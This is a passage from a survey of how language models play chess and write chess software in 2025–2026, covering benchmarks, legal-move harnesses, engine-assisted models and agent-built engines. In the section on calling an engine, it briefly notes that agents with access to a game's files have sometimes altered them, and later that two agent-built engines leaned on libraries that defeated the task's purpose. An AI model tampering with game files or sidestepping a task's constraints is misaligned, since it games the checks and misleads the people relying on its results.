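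Claude's paper does not give the prompt, the retry rule or the reasoning effort behind the rating of 1149, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap each one caused. At high reasoning effort, the higher figure is better supported, because chessbenchllm's rating of 2178 comes from a separate set of games on a similar scale. But the same two tests' ratings of GPT-5.6 Sol differ by 484 points, more than their margins of error can explain. Any language model's rating therefore reflects its harness and settings as well as the model itself.

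### Rotated and impossible positions

Most positions in these tests look like ordinary chess. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), Hu, Cao and colleagues tested whether models read unfamiliar positions equally well. They asked six models to score each position in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), then asked again after changing the position in a way that should not matter.

One change was to turn the board by 180 degrees. Pawns move in a fixed direction, so the researchers used positions without pawns. For example, take a white king on g1, a white rook on d4 and a black king on e8. After the rotation they stand on b8, e5 and d1. Every piece attacks the same pieces as before, and the position is worth the same to each side. In FEN, the piece field is simply the original written backwards:

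`4k3/8/8/8/3R4/8/8/6K1`

`1K6/8/8/4R3/8/8/8/3k4`

All six models failed this test. The best gave scores within 300 centipawns of each other for only 10.6% of 500 pairs, each made up of a position and its rotated version. The models often misread the board. They gave no score for 1,367 of the 3,000 rotated positions, usually on the grounds that the position was illegal. In 818 cases the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, although each side had exactly one. The same positions before rotation produced only 355 refusals.

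Hu and colleagues suggest that the models are used to FEN records with Black's pieces near the beginning and White's near the end. The original and rotated positions were equally strange in other ways, because the researchers had made them by playing random moves and removing the pawns, so the rise in refusals points to the rotation. Of the six models, only Gemini 2.5 Flash used reasoning, and it was consistent on only 3.6% of the pairs. All six date from 2025, and newer reasoning models may do better.

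Earlier researchers had found that Stockfish and Leela can also score equivalent positions differently, although Stockfish becomes much more consistent when it searches deeper. Hu and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of positions that Stockfish scored within 80 centipawns of each other.

A second test used 500 positions that can't occur in chess, such as boards with two white kings or a white pawn on the first rank. The prompt told the models to check each position and refuse to score an illegal one. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 96.0% of them and GPT-5.1 refused 90.0%, but DeepSeek's chat model refused only 44.2%. DeepSeek's model evaluated one position with a white pawn on g1 as completely winning for White.

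Stockfish also scored that position, giving White an advantage of 511 centipawns. It had the pawn's exact location, but its programmers had assumed that users would supply a valid position. Scoring an impossible position is therefore poor evidence that a program lacks an accurate record of where the pieces are. The models' failure is different because they were explicitly told to check whether the position was valid.

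### What a high puzzle score can hide

*Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, May 2026) questions whether puzzle scores show an understanding of chess. Tang trained KinGPT, a network with 25 million parameters, only on positions paired with their best moves. On puzzles that end in checkmate within three moves, KinGPT's best version found the right move in 84.6% of positions, compared with 27.9% for ChessGPT, a language model with about 3 billion parameters that was further trained on chess games and chess writing.

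A version of KinGPT trained on 13.3 million puzzles gave legal moves in 98.5% of the test positions, while another version, trained on about 55,000 positions from Stockfish's games, did so in 28.3%. The training sets differ in size as well as type, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training on puzzles.

Small changes to the prompt also had large and inconsistent effects. Tang told the models how many moves it would take to force checkmate. This raised the share of legal moves from 5.5% to 20.0% for OpenLLaMA, a general model with 3 billion parameters, but lowered it from 19.3% to 3.1% for RedPajama, a model of the same size.

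Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the chess-trained models' scores. KinGPT shows that a narrow model can score well without any wider ability, but it doesn't prove that other models get their scores the same way. The experiments included no leading general model. Their main lesson for the benchmarks above is the need to test puzzle solving, full games and legal moves in unusual positions separately.

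Tang then gave RedPajama up to ten attempts per position, with a chess engine checking its answers, explaining each rejection and listing the legal moves. RedPajama gave a legal answer in 95.3% of positions, compared with 50.8% when it had ten attempts without feedback. It found the right move in 21.2%, up from 2.0%. That gain is less impressive than it looks, because in a position with 30 legal moves and one solution, a program that tried ten different legal moves at random would find the solution a third of the time.

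### From illegal moves to missing world models

In June 2025 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, used chess to argue that these models do not build reliable world models. A world model is a record of what exists and its current state, which a system updates as things change and uses when it acts. A chess engine's internal board is a simple example.

Marcus's first premise is that language models have had ample opportunity to learn chess. Their training text contains the rules many times over and huge numbers of recorded games, and a chatbot can recite the rules on request. If models can build a world model from text, they should be able to build one of a small board with exact rules. One possible reply is that chess is only a tiny part of a general model's training. The small networks from the previous section, trained only on games, made almost entirely legal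 moves and had a readable internal board. A general model's failures may therefore reflect what its training emphasised rather than a limit on what any network can learn from text.

Language models still make illegal moves, especially once a game leaves familiar openings, and there was plenty of evidence of this in 2025. A chess column in The Spectator about games between language models called the models' play woeful and their "mental model" of the world deficient, though it noted that most of the games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification. The openings often made sense, and almost all were Sicilian Defences, which people write about a great deal.

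Later results weaken this premise but do not refute it. By November 2026, between 98% and 100% of the leading models' moves on chessbenchllm were legal. But that harness supplies the current position with every request, so the models do not have to keep track of the pieces, and their scores do not rule out Marcus's claim that models lose track of a changing world. The blindfold test in ChessArena comes closer to testing that claim, and there even o3 gave a legal move only 86.9% of the time.

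One argument is that an illegal move means the system's record of the board is missing or wrong, because a system that kept an accurate record and applied the rules would not make illegal moves. Claude's paper on ChessBench makes the same inference. Its main evidence is that providing a list of legal moves raised Claude Opus's share of legal moves from 8% to 73%.

This evidence does not fit the conclusion well. Copying a move from a list requires no knowledge of the board, yet Opus failed 27% of the time. Those failures must have another cause, such as using the wrong format or ignoring instructions, which may also explain some of the failures without the list. The paper acknowledges that the test cannot distinguish losing track of the board from failing to work out the legal moves.

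DeepSeek-R1 could evidently read a position and apply the rules to one piece, but did not always do so when choosing a move. Liu and colleagues asked it about 200 individual squares. It identified the contents correctly every time, and 99.2% of the moves it listed for those pieces were legal. When it had to choose a move in a given position, 17.5% of its answers were not legal moves, though some answers may have hit the limit of 16,384 tokens.

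Another reply is that people who know the rules also make illegal moves, which is why FIDE has penalties for them. A single illegal move therefore doesn't show that a model doesn't know the rules. The reply is less convincing when one in every ten of a model's moves is illegal, because an experienced player who can see the board almost never makes illegal moves that often.

Marcus concludes that language models lack robust world models, and that if they fail in chess they will fail in messier parts of the world too. If this means that general models' knowledge of a position is unreliable, the blindfold results and the extra kings that models saw on rotated boards fit his conclusion. The stronger claim that such networks have no internal board at all conflicts with the experiments in which researchers changed that board and the moves changed with it. Reasoning models are harder to judge because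 they can write the position down as they work and consult it later.

Conclusions about chess need separate evidence before they are extended to other tasks. A model may have little training in chess and a great deal in a field such as programming, where it can run its code and see what went wrong. A model that learned to play chess without illegal moves could still lose track of events in a long story or a business negotiation.

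## Language models joined to chess software, 2025–2026

Developers who want a language model to play reliable chess can give part of the work to ordinary chess software. This table lists six ways to do this, roughly in order of how much of the chess the software handles.

| Arrangement | Does it keep illegal moves off the board? | Who judges which move is good? |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt lists the legal moves | not by itself | the model |
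| A mask blocks illegal output | yes | the model |
| Code checks the answer and asks again | yes, but the model may never give a legal move | the model |
| The model guides a search | only if code supplies the rules | the model, corrected by the search |
| The model calls an engine | yes, if code plays the engine's move directly | the engine |
| An engine's internal numbers feed into the model | not by itself | the model and the engine together |

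### A list of legal moves in the prompt

Listing the legal moves in the prompt makes illegal moves rarer but does not eliminate them. The list's effect on move quality is less clear.

Liu and colleagues noticed that models without built-in reasoning often stopped analysing when they had the list. In one example, White could recapture a pawn on d4 in a Sicilian Defence. With the list, Alibaba's model Qwen3-235B answered e4-e5 without any explanation. Without the list, it compared five moves and moved a bishop to c4, which Liu and colleagues consider better. But this longer analysis was also poor, as the model mistook the opening for the Scotch Game and rated one capture lower because of a queen reply that Black's own pawn on d6 blocks.

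Their test of 1,000 positions gives a broader picture. The table shows how often each model chose one of Stockfish's three best moves.

| Model | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---:|---:|
| o3 | 58.7% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.9% | 29.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.7% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.9% | 17.0% |

The most striking case is GPT-4.1, which gave 259 more legal answers with the list but 34 fewer top-three moves. Each of the three declines, taken alone, is small enough to be due to chance. The other two models, including the one in the example, improved, so the list does not make models choose worse in general.

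Liu and colleagues also used Stockfish to train a small model, Qwen3-8B. An answer earned 0.1 points for the right format, 0.3 for a legal move and 0.6 for one of Stockfish's top moves. After training on examples and then with this scoring, the model chose a top-three move from the list 40.2% of the time, up from 13.4%. Its share of legal answers rose from 9.8% to 87.6% without the list but fell from 96.2% to 92.9% with it, so even a model trained this way needs its answers checked.

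### A mask on the output

A legal-move mask rules out illegal moves, and it greatly improved the small chess models of Frisoni and colleagues. Masking is harder when a move takes several tokens, because after each token the program has to work out which next tokens can still lead to a legal move.

Blocking tokens one at a time can also distort the model's choice of move. In the sample position from the first section, White cannot castle, but the king can move to d1 or e2. Suppose a model writes the starting square as one token and the arrival square as another. It gives e1 a probability of 50% and divides the rest among legal moves by other pieces. After e1, it gives g1 (castling) 98%, and d1 and e2 1% each. The mask allows e1, because the king has legal moves, but then blocks g1. The program therefore moves the king to d1 or e2 half the time, although the model gave those two moves a combined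 probability of only 1%.

To avoid this, the program can calculate the probability of each complete legal move and divide each probability by the total. The two king moves then get 0.01/0.51, or about 2%. This takes more computing because the program has to score all 45 legal moves in the position.

With a reasoning model, the mask must apply only to the final answer. If the reasoning ends in an illegal move, the mask replaces it with a legal one that may not appear in the reasoning at all. The developer also needs control over how the software picks tokens, which is easy with an open model but depends on the provider with a closed one.

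### Checking the answer and asking again

A harness without that control can check the finished answer instead. *A Harness for LLM Chess*, a hobbyist's post on Lichess, describes a program that sends the model the current position each turn and reads the move from a fixed part of the answer. The program checks the move with python-chess, a standard chess library, and asks again if the move is illegal. It also gives each model its own earlier reasoning so that the model can continue a plan.

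The hobbyist blames many of the models' errors on having to reconstruct the board from a conversation, but the post gives no measurements. Even when every prompt included the board, some answers were so far off that the hobbyist checked the logs to see whether the model had received the board.

As long as the checker is correct, no illegal move reaches the board. The checker can be a library or, less safely, code that the model wrote itself. But the model may still fail to give a legal move. If each try is legal with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that k tries all fail is

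(1 − p)^k

With p = 0.9 and four tries, this is 0.1^4, or one in 10,000.

Errors from a misread board are not independent, because a model that has misplaced a piece will probably misplace it again. Suppose a model reads 95% of positions correctly, and 99% of its tries in those positions are legal. In the other 5%, only 20% of its tries are legal. About 95% of first tries are legal overall, so the formula, which assumes independent tries, gives four failures in a row a chance of about six in a million. The actual chance is about 0.05 × 0.8^4, or 2%. At that rate, the model would forfeit more than half of its 40-move games.

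Language models also fail to give legal moves in real games, even when they are allowed retries. Kimi K2 lost this way in Google's knockout tournament. In ChessArena, Liu and colleagues allowed five retries, yet 31.1% of all games ended because a model gave no legal move.

Retries work better against formatting errors. In ChessArena games without a list of legal moves, 51.1% of o3's attempts contained no move the harness could read, while only 1.6% contained an illegal one. o3 was still the highest-rated language model, so it must usually have given a usable answer on a later try.

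Telling the model what was wrong and listing the legal moves can help when it has misread the board, as it did for RedPajama in Tang's experiment. If every try fails, the harness can end the game or play a random legal move. A random move keeps the game going, but it is chosen without regard to whether it is good.

### Letting the model guide a search

The systems described so far mostly accept the model's first judgement of a position. A search can correct that judgement by examining the moves that could follow. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this with a 2.7-billion-parameter network from Google DeepMind. The network has the same architecture as Google's Gemini language models, but the researchers trained it only on text records of games, so it cannot hold a conversation. Stockfish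 supplied about 54 billion move evaluations for the chess training data.

The network takes a position and a move as text and writes out the new position, the legal moves and an estimated chance of winning for each move. It can therefore replace the move generator, the internal board and the evaluation function.

In what the researchers call external search, ordinary code runs a Monte Carlo tree search like AlphaZero's, but uses the network to predict what each move leads to. Most of the probability goes to the network's five highest-rated moves, with 5% spread over all the moves so that the search can still find one the network underrated. More simulations made the program stronger but very slow.

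| Simulations per move | Estimated rating | Average time per search |
|---:|---:|---:|
| none | 2923 | |
| 100 | 2988 | 40 seconds |
| 250 | 3088 | 114 seconds |
| 500 | 3131 | 187 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 378 seconds |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 729 seconds |

These ratings are too high. Schultz and colleagues based them on the blitz ratings of several Stockfish versions, which had two seconds per move, while the largest search took twelve minutes. The comparison between versions of their program is more reliable. On the tournament's own scale, 2,000 simulations added 340 points, which implies an expected score of about 88% against the version without search.

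The network chose a legal move in 99.9% of puzzle positions and on 99.6% of randomly generated boards that could not occur in normal play. These rates are high for a program with no coded rules, but unlike the mask that DeepMind kept for MuZero's actual moves, they do not guarantee legality.

The search code discards any branch where the network's output breaks the required format. It cannot detect a piece on the wrong square if the format is correct, because it keeps no board of its own to check the output against. The network had not learned to track positions well enough in the board game Hex, so the researchers used ordinary code to apply the rules of that game.

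They also trained a version to do the search itself, which they call internal search. Its training text contained search trees written out line by line, with positions scored by Stockfish. To choose a move, this version writes out several moves, the replies to them and their values, and then names its choice. In one example, the network's first choice was a move to d6, but after writing out the replies it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. It played better when it wrote out larger trees. In 99.6% of 5,980 positions, the tree had the requested shape. No separate program checks the moves in these trees, so an error in one line can affect the final choice.

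### Calling an engine

A harness can also let a language model call a chess engine as a tool. If the harness plays the engine's move directly, the model has no part in choosing it, so the play is as legal and as strong as the engine's. If the model copies the move into its own answer, it can make a copying error or choose a different move, so a separate program still has to check the answer. Agents with access to a game's files have sometimes altered them, so the program that enforces the rules must run where the agent cannot tamper with it.

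A language model can add an explanation. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain chess moves to club players, with and without tools that could look up pieces, check whether moves were legal and run Stockfish. They split each explanation into small claims, such as "the queen attacks the bishop on b4", and had GPT-5.4 verify them with similar tools. They also compared the explanations with ideas that human experts had pointed out.

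The last column below measures how well a model recognises bad moves. It combines the share of bad moves that the model criticises with the share of its criticisms that are correct, and 100 is perfect. In each column, the first figure is without tools and the second is with them.

| Model | False claims | Expert ideas covered | Recognising bad moves |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% → 9.2% | 44.6% → 44.0% | 12.5 → 97.6 |
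| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% → 13.4% | 45.3% → 58.3% | 22.2 → 93.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% → 6.7% | 58.2% → 48.2% | 25.4 → 64.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% → 14.6% | 30.1% → 53.2% | 23.9 → 83.9 |

The large gains in the last column mainly show that the models can repeat an engine's evaluation, because Hebbar and colleagues also used an engine to decide which moves were bad. Choosing what to explain was harder. With tools, GPT-5.4 made far fewer false claims but covered no more of the experts' ideas. Gemini with tools wrote nothing for 29.8% of the moves because it had reached its limit on tool calls, which lowered its scores in the last two columns.

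The error rates are estimates, since GPT-5.4 judged every model, including itself. Even with tools, it missed 21% of 29 errors that four human players had all identified with high confidence, and it missed 48% without tools.

### Feeding an engine's internal numbers into the model

When a language model calls a chess engine, it usually receives a few recommended moves and scores as text. A neural chess engine represents each position internally as thousands of numbers, which hold much more information. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model does better when it also receives some of these numbers.

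Researchers trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model with the same method. Both could query a Leela network about a position and receive its top moves and scores as text. One version also received 1,024 of Leela's internal numbers, which a small connecting network turned into 32 extra tokens in the model's input.

The version with the extra tokens did better than the text-only version on all six tasks. It predicted human players' moves 53% of the time, against 45%, and its ranking of puzzles by interest had a correlation of 0.52 with people's ratings, against 0.08. Filling the 32 tokens with a simpler encoding of the board instead of Leela's numbers gave much worse results, so the extra tokens alone do not explain the gain.

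The text-only version followed the engine's top recommendation in 62–76% of cases on every task. This is reasonable when the goal is to play well, but less so when it is to predict the moves of weaker players. On that prediction task, the other version more often consulted the engine and then chose a different move. S I and colleagues conclude that text is a bottleneck. Their experiment supports this for the short summary they used, but a fuller text report might have closed some of the gap.

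Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton used a similar design for Queen, a model from October 2026 that plays chess and explains its moves. Queen connects BT5, the Leela network described earlier, to SmolLM3, a small general language model with little or no chess training. It has about four billion parameters, including the connecting layers.

BT5 reads the position from a FEN record and produces a set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Sixteen connecting layers make these available to the language model as it writes. Each one changes the language model's internal numbers x to

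x + tanh(α) · A(x, e)

Here e is BT5's numbers, and A is a cross-attention layer, which takes a weighted average over the squares, with weights that depend on the text so far. The factor tanh(α) controls how much of this average to add, and it starts at zero so that the untrained connection does not disturb the language model.

The researchers first trained only the connection and some new tokens for squares and pieces, using questions that a program could answer. The questions began with where the pieces stand, then covered legal moves and captures, and later positions up to eight moves ahead. On new questions, the model was right 99.97% of the time about where pieces stood, 98.97% of the time about moves in the current position, and 96.07% of the time about moves in future positions.

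Next, the researchers trained it on about 8,400 explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol. This first version had a rating of 1782 on the Lichess scale and sometimes recommended illegal moves. They then improved it in seven rounds:

1. The model suggests three moves in each of roughly 400,000 positions. If all three are mistakes, Stockfish's best move replaces the worst one.
2. The model analyses the three resulting positions. If it makes a mistake in one of them, the process starts again from that position.
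3. Another language model combines the three analyses into one explanation of the original position.
4. Stockfish compares the new line of play with the model's earlier one, and the program discards the explanation if the new line is worse.
5. The model trains on the remaining explanations.

The model thus learns to write in a single analysis what previously took several, much as AlphaZero's network learned from its own searches. Stockfish provides part of the evaluation during training, but Queen does not use Stockfish during play.

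Queen's rating rose, with one dip, to 2697. That is close to the median grandmaster's 2730 and almost 500 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. Queen's 32 games are too few to distinguish its strength from the median grandmaster's, but enough to show that it is well ahead of Gemini.

To find out how much BT5 contributed, the researchers replaced its numbers with a written list of the pieces and their squares, which gave the language model the position without BT5's analysis. They then repeated the training up to the first version. The rating fell from 1782 to 514, which is probably the bottom of the scale, because another model in the paper has the same rating after losing all 32 of its games. The share of puzzles in which the model's first move was sound fell from 73.9% to 9.7%. The researchers did not run the seven rounds on this version, so it is unclear how far it could have recovered.

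The researchers tested whether Queen simply copies BT5's preferred move and adds an explanation afterwards. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, Queen disagreed with BT5 53.8% of the time. Queen therefore does not always copy BT5, but this result is little evidence about positions where the choice matters.

Queen has no mask to block illegal moves, so nothing guarantees that its moves are legal. On 1,000 positions from human games, its first move was sound 97.1% of the time, so at most 2.9% of those first moves were illegal.

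Queen's explanations are weaker than its play. GPT-5.6 Sol graded them from 1 to 5, using Stockfish's analysis as a reference. Queen scored 3.51 for the moves and variations discussed, the same as Sol, but only 2.76 for the correct use of chess ideas such as forks and pins, against 3.61 for Sol and 3.30 for Gemini. Sol may have favoured its own style, but some of the errors are plain. One sample explanation describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, although Black's knights start on b8 and g8. The training rounds compare lines of play with Stockfish's but do not check the descriptions around them, so a wrong description can carry over from one round to the next.

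## Language models that write game programs, 2025–2026

In nearly all the arrangements described so far, people wrote the software that applies the rules. A language model can also write that software, and the program can follow the rules more reliably than the model does when it plays the game itself.

A language model that plays chess directly has to apply the rules on every move and can get them wrong each time. If it writes a move generator instead, it states each rule once. Tests can run the program on thousands of positions before its first real game, and each failed test gives the model a specific position to work on. Once the code is correct, the computer follows the same instructions every time.

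Mistakes in code are also more consistent than a model's own mistakes. A model may castle through a bishop in one game and not in the next, whereas a program that doesn't check for the bishop allows the move every time. This makes the fault easy to reproduce, and once corrected, it doesn't return. But the tests can all miss a fault that affects only rare positions.

### AutoHarness

Illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller relative of Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the Game Arena chess competition. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, had the same model write a program to check its own moves. It wrote two functions in the programming language Python, both of which receive the board as text:

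- `propose_action(board)` returns a move that should be legal.
- `is_legal_action(board, action)` reports whether a given move is legal.

The researchers deleted any list of legal moves from the game's text, so the functions could not simply copy one. The model then improved its code in rounds:

1. The code plays up to 1,000 moves in ten parallel copies of the game. A run stops if the code makes an illegal move or crashes.
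2. The software collects up to five of these failures, with their error messages.
3. If `is_legal_action` had accepted the illegal move, the model must correct both functions. If it had rejected the move, only `propose_action` needs correcting.
4. The model receives the old code and the failures, and writes a new version.

A new version can be worse than the old one, so the software keeps the versions in a tree and can return to an earlier branch. It chooses which version to revise next by Thompson sampling. For each version, it draws a random number from the range that is plausible given its results so far, then picks the version with the highest number. A version with many legal moves usually gets the highest number, but one with few trials has a wide range and is sometimes picked instead.

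The process ends when every move is legal or time runs out. It took 14.5 rounds on average for the 32 games that the researchers later used in matches. Chess took 64 rounds, the most of any game, but luck played a large part, since two other versions of chess took only 16 and 19.

In the final test, the code played ten new runs of each of the 145 games, with 1,000 moves per run, and every move was legal. The games are less varied than 145 unrelated games would be, because they include thirteen versions of the dice game Pig and nine of the number puzzle 2048.

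This test would not catch a function that rejects legal moves. The chess diagram in the paper shows the pieces but not the castling or en passant rights. A program given only this diagram could avoid illegal castling by never castling, and would still score 100%.

### Playing with the generated code

During play, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a move and `is_legal_action` checked it. If the function rejected the move, the model received a warning and tried again. In Lou and colleagues' results for one-player games, between 0.1% and 3.4% of moves were still illegal in seven of the 16 games, although they write that the check prevents all illegal moves. This is probably because the training runs tested moves that the code proposed, while in play the code had to check moves that the model proposed. In a peg-jumping puzzle, the check raised the share of legal moves from 68.0% to 98.3%.

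With its checker, Flash won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro across 16 two-player games, and Pro won 38.2%. Pro was not tested with a checker, so the result partly reflects its illegal moves.

They also had Flash write a program that chooses the moves itself, so no language model is needed during play. During training, a version of the program scored 0 if it made an illegal move and 0.5 + 0.5r otherwise, where r is the game's reward from 0 to 1, so any version that played legally scored higher than one that didn't. Training took 89.4 rounds on average.

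| Player | Average reward in 16 one-player games |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 0.635 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with its checker | 0.745 |
| GPT-5.2 at high effort | 0.844 |
| Program written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.870 |

The program made no illegal moves and cost almost nothing to run, while the GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640. It beat GPT-5.2 at high effort by large margins in three games and did worse in five. Lou and colleagues did not try this approach with two-player games, where good play often requires looking ahead. To look ahead, the program would also need to work out what each move leads to.

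### Writing the whole rule set

In the general game playing competitions described earlier, people wrote the rules in a formal language. For *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules in ordinary English, along with records of five games of random moves, and had it turn them into a program. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists what such a program must do: carry out a move, list the legal moves, identify whose turn it is, give the final rewards, and report what each player can see.

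The researchers' software turned every move in the five records into tests. Given the recorded position and move, the program had to produce the recorded next position, reward and legal moves. The software sent failed tests back to the model so that it could correct the program. Once the program was ready, an ordinary Monte Carlo tree search chose moves without the language model, using the program to look ahead with 1,000 simulations per move.

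In nine of ten games, this approach beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly. In the five games without hidden information, the search played about as well with the rules the model had written as it did with the true rules.

Lou and colleagues consider writing out the full rules of a complex game needless work if a simple strategy will do, and they point out that this approach does not use the language model's own judgement of moves. But a search can correct a poor choice among legal moves, which a legality check alone cannot do.

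### When one rule is missing

If the program lists an illegal move as legal, the search may choose it. If the program has the wrong rule for how the game ends, the search may choose only legal moves, but ones that lead toward the wrong result.

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured the second kind of harm in a small chess-like game on a 5×5 board. Under an added rule, the player with more pieces won if both generals (the equivalent of kings) were still on the board after 100 plies. This rule decided 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between players that used search. A program without the rule scored 40.4% against an opponent with the full rules, compared with about 50% when both players had the full rules.

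The usual tests can easily miss such an error, because they use random games. If a rule affects a share r of random games, the chance that N games all miss it is

(1 − r)^N

Multiplying this by the cost of the error, here 9.1 percentage points, gives the expected loss from relying on the test.

| Random games in the test | Chance of missing the rule | Expected loss, in percentage points |
|---:|---:|---:|
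| 5 | 88% | 8.0 |
| 40 | 36% | 3.3 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.05 |

Aguilar Martín then had GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, write the program 20 times from a description that left out the rule. Nine of the programs passed the test, and those nine scored only 34.5% in play. In ten other runs, the sample included a game decided by the missing rule, along with its result, but none of those programs passed. With the complete description, all 20 programs passed and scored 47.1%. Aguilar Martín concludes that these models translate rules they are given but do not work out missing ones from examples.

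Colossus had this kind of fault in chess, where it missed promotions that blocked a check. Perft is a stronger test than a sample of random games, but it needs known totals, and nobody has published any for a newly invented game. Aguilar Martín therefore recommends also testing positions that a competent player reaches, or measuring results in play.

### Chess engines written by coding agents

Coding agents are language models that can edit files and run programs. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026) describes 34 chess engines that two such agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, built between February and April 2026. The engines are written in 17 programming languages, including some very poorly suited to chess, such as TeX, which is designed for typesetting documents, and Brainfuck, which has only eight commands.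 Acher supervised the work, asking for an engine or for better play without telling the agents which methods to use.

The agents produced at least one working engine in every language. Most engines used alpha-beta search, iterative deepening, quiescence search and a transposition table, all methods from earlier computer chess programs. The agents usually tested their work without being asked. Of the 34 engines, 26 came with a perft test, and the agents set up matches against Stockfish for 30.

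These tests were necessary because the first versions often contained errors. In one Ruby project, 44% of Acher's prompts asked for fixes, mainly for move-generation bugs that perft kept exposing. In a COBOL project, 39% of the prompts asked for fixes for crashes and illegal moves that appeared during matches.

Acher and Jézéquel later rated most of the engines in a common test against opponents of known strength. The table shows one engine in each of six languages.

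| Language | Agent's own estimate | Rating in the common test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Java | 2212 | 2096 |
| Rust | 1879 | 1989 |
| Python | 1800 | 1616 |
| x86-64 assembly | 2481 | 1403 |
| COBOL | 1630 | 1274 |
| SQL | 900–1020 | 523 |

The Java engine was the strongest. The margins of error range from 55 points for the Python engine to almost 300 for the SQL one. Seven of the 34 engines have no rating from the common test because, for example, they ran only in a web browser or needed more than 30 seconds per move.

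The programming language made a large difference to playing strength, because slower code examines fewer positions in the same time. When an agent translated the Java engine into Rust and COBOL, the Rust version reached a rating of 1922 and the COBOL version 1404.

Most of the agents' own estimates of their programs' ratings were too high, often by hundreds of points. The agents had played too few games with too little time per move, and relied on Stockfish's adjustable strength settings, which were inaccurate. Stockfish set to 2400 played at about 2050 on the test computer.

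Such errors matter because an agent uses its estimate to decide which changes to keep and when to stop. Acher and Jézéquel reran one agent on an engine in C, with the same model and starting code but better-calibrated opponents. The engine's rating rose from 1415 to 1798, at a cost of about $30. The agent had fixed a fault in the transposition table and enlarged the table, but because it had played only 14 games per opponent, it estimated that the engine had barely improved. This was a single trial, so other engines might gain less.

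Two engines also relied on existing libraries for the rules, which defeated the purpose of the task. When asked for an engine in CSS, a language for styling web pages, an agent used the Python library python-chess for the rules and CSS to draw the board. A Rust engine used a library for its board and legal moves. This left the hardest part of the rules untested, though in an ordinary project using a library would be sensible, and probably safer than writing a new move generator. When Acher asked for a new Rust engine without the library, the new engine was stronger, at 1989 against 1723, though far more work also went into it.

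### Sable

A much stronger engine appeared in June 2026. In *Sable 1.6*, a post on the computer chess forum TalkChess, Dylan Hogarth describes building it with Claude in about a week. Claude wrote all the code, ran perft tests and played test games in its own workspace. Hogarth set the goals, made the design decisions, and ran the training and the main strength tests on a home computer.

Like Stockfish, Sable combines alpha-beta search with an NNUE network. The network learned over four rounds from games the engine played against itself. In each round, the latest network scored the positions used to train the next one.

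Hogarth estimated Sable's strength at about 3200 on CCRL's blitz scale, after 640 games against four versions of other engines with published ratings. The four separate results gave estimates from 3150 to 3260. A forum user then ran a 72-game test that put Sable at 3356. That user had set the scale by guessing Stockfish's rating, and later suggested subtracting 150 points, which gives 3206. The agreement is encouraging, but the user suggested the correction after Hogarth had posted the first estimate, and the margin of error was about 65 points.

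Sable's estimated rating is about 1,100 points higher than that of the best engine in Acher and Jézéquel's study. The neural network probably explains only part of the gap, since switching to NNUE gained Stockfish about 90 points. Sable also uses more search techniques than most of the 34 engines, and Hogarth checked its strength at every step. Uri Blass asked on the forum which techniques were Claude's idea and which were Hogarth's. The answer matters for judging what Claude could do alone, because Acher deliberately suggested no techniques to his agents.

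### How much depends on public chess knowledge

The forum user who tested Sable also complained that AI makes it possible to steal code and mix it together. Hogarth says none of Sable's code comes from another engine, and the user did not identify any copied passage in the complaint.

Acher and Jézéquel checked for copying more systematically. They excluded translations and other special cases, then searched the remaining 29 engines for chess libraries, distinctive pieces of well-known programs, and statements by the agents that they had adapted an existing engine. They found none of these in 27 engines. The other two were the CSS and Rust engines that used libraries. The search could have missed some copying because the list of distinctive pieces was short, but several engines were written in languages in which they found no comparable earlier engine.

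The agents still relied heavily on published knowledge. Quiescence search often skips captures that cannot bring the score close enough to matter, even with an allowance for winning a queen. Eleven of the 26 engines compared had this feature, and all eleven set the allowance between 900 and 950 hundredths of a pawn, close to the value in the Chess Programming Wiki. The agents had apparently learned a common design and written new code for it. The wiki also publishes perft totals, which an agent can use to check its work.

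New games are a better test of whether a model can write rules it has not seen. Lehrach and colleagues invented four of their ten games for this purpose. For the five games with hidden information, they measured how often the finished program correctly predicted the result of a move in games it had not seen.

| Game | Invented for the study | Requests to the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---:|---:|
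| Leduc poker | no | 4.4 | 99.8% |
| Quadranto | yes | 6 | 100.0% |
| Bargaining | no | 23 | 98.3% |
| Hand of war | yes | 144 | 98.1% |
| Gin rummy | no | 500 | 74.6% |

The model did worst on gin rummy, a well-known card game with complicated scoring, and best on one of the invented games. The complexity of the rules therefore seems to matter more than whether the game was in the model's training data, at least when the model is given written rules.

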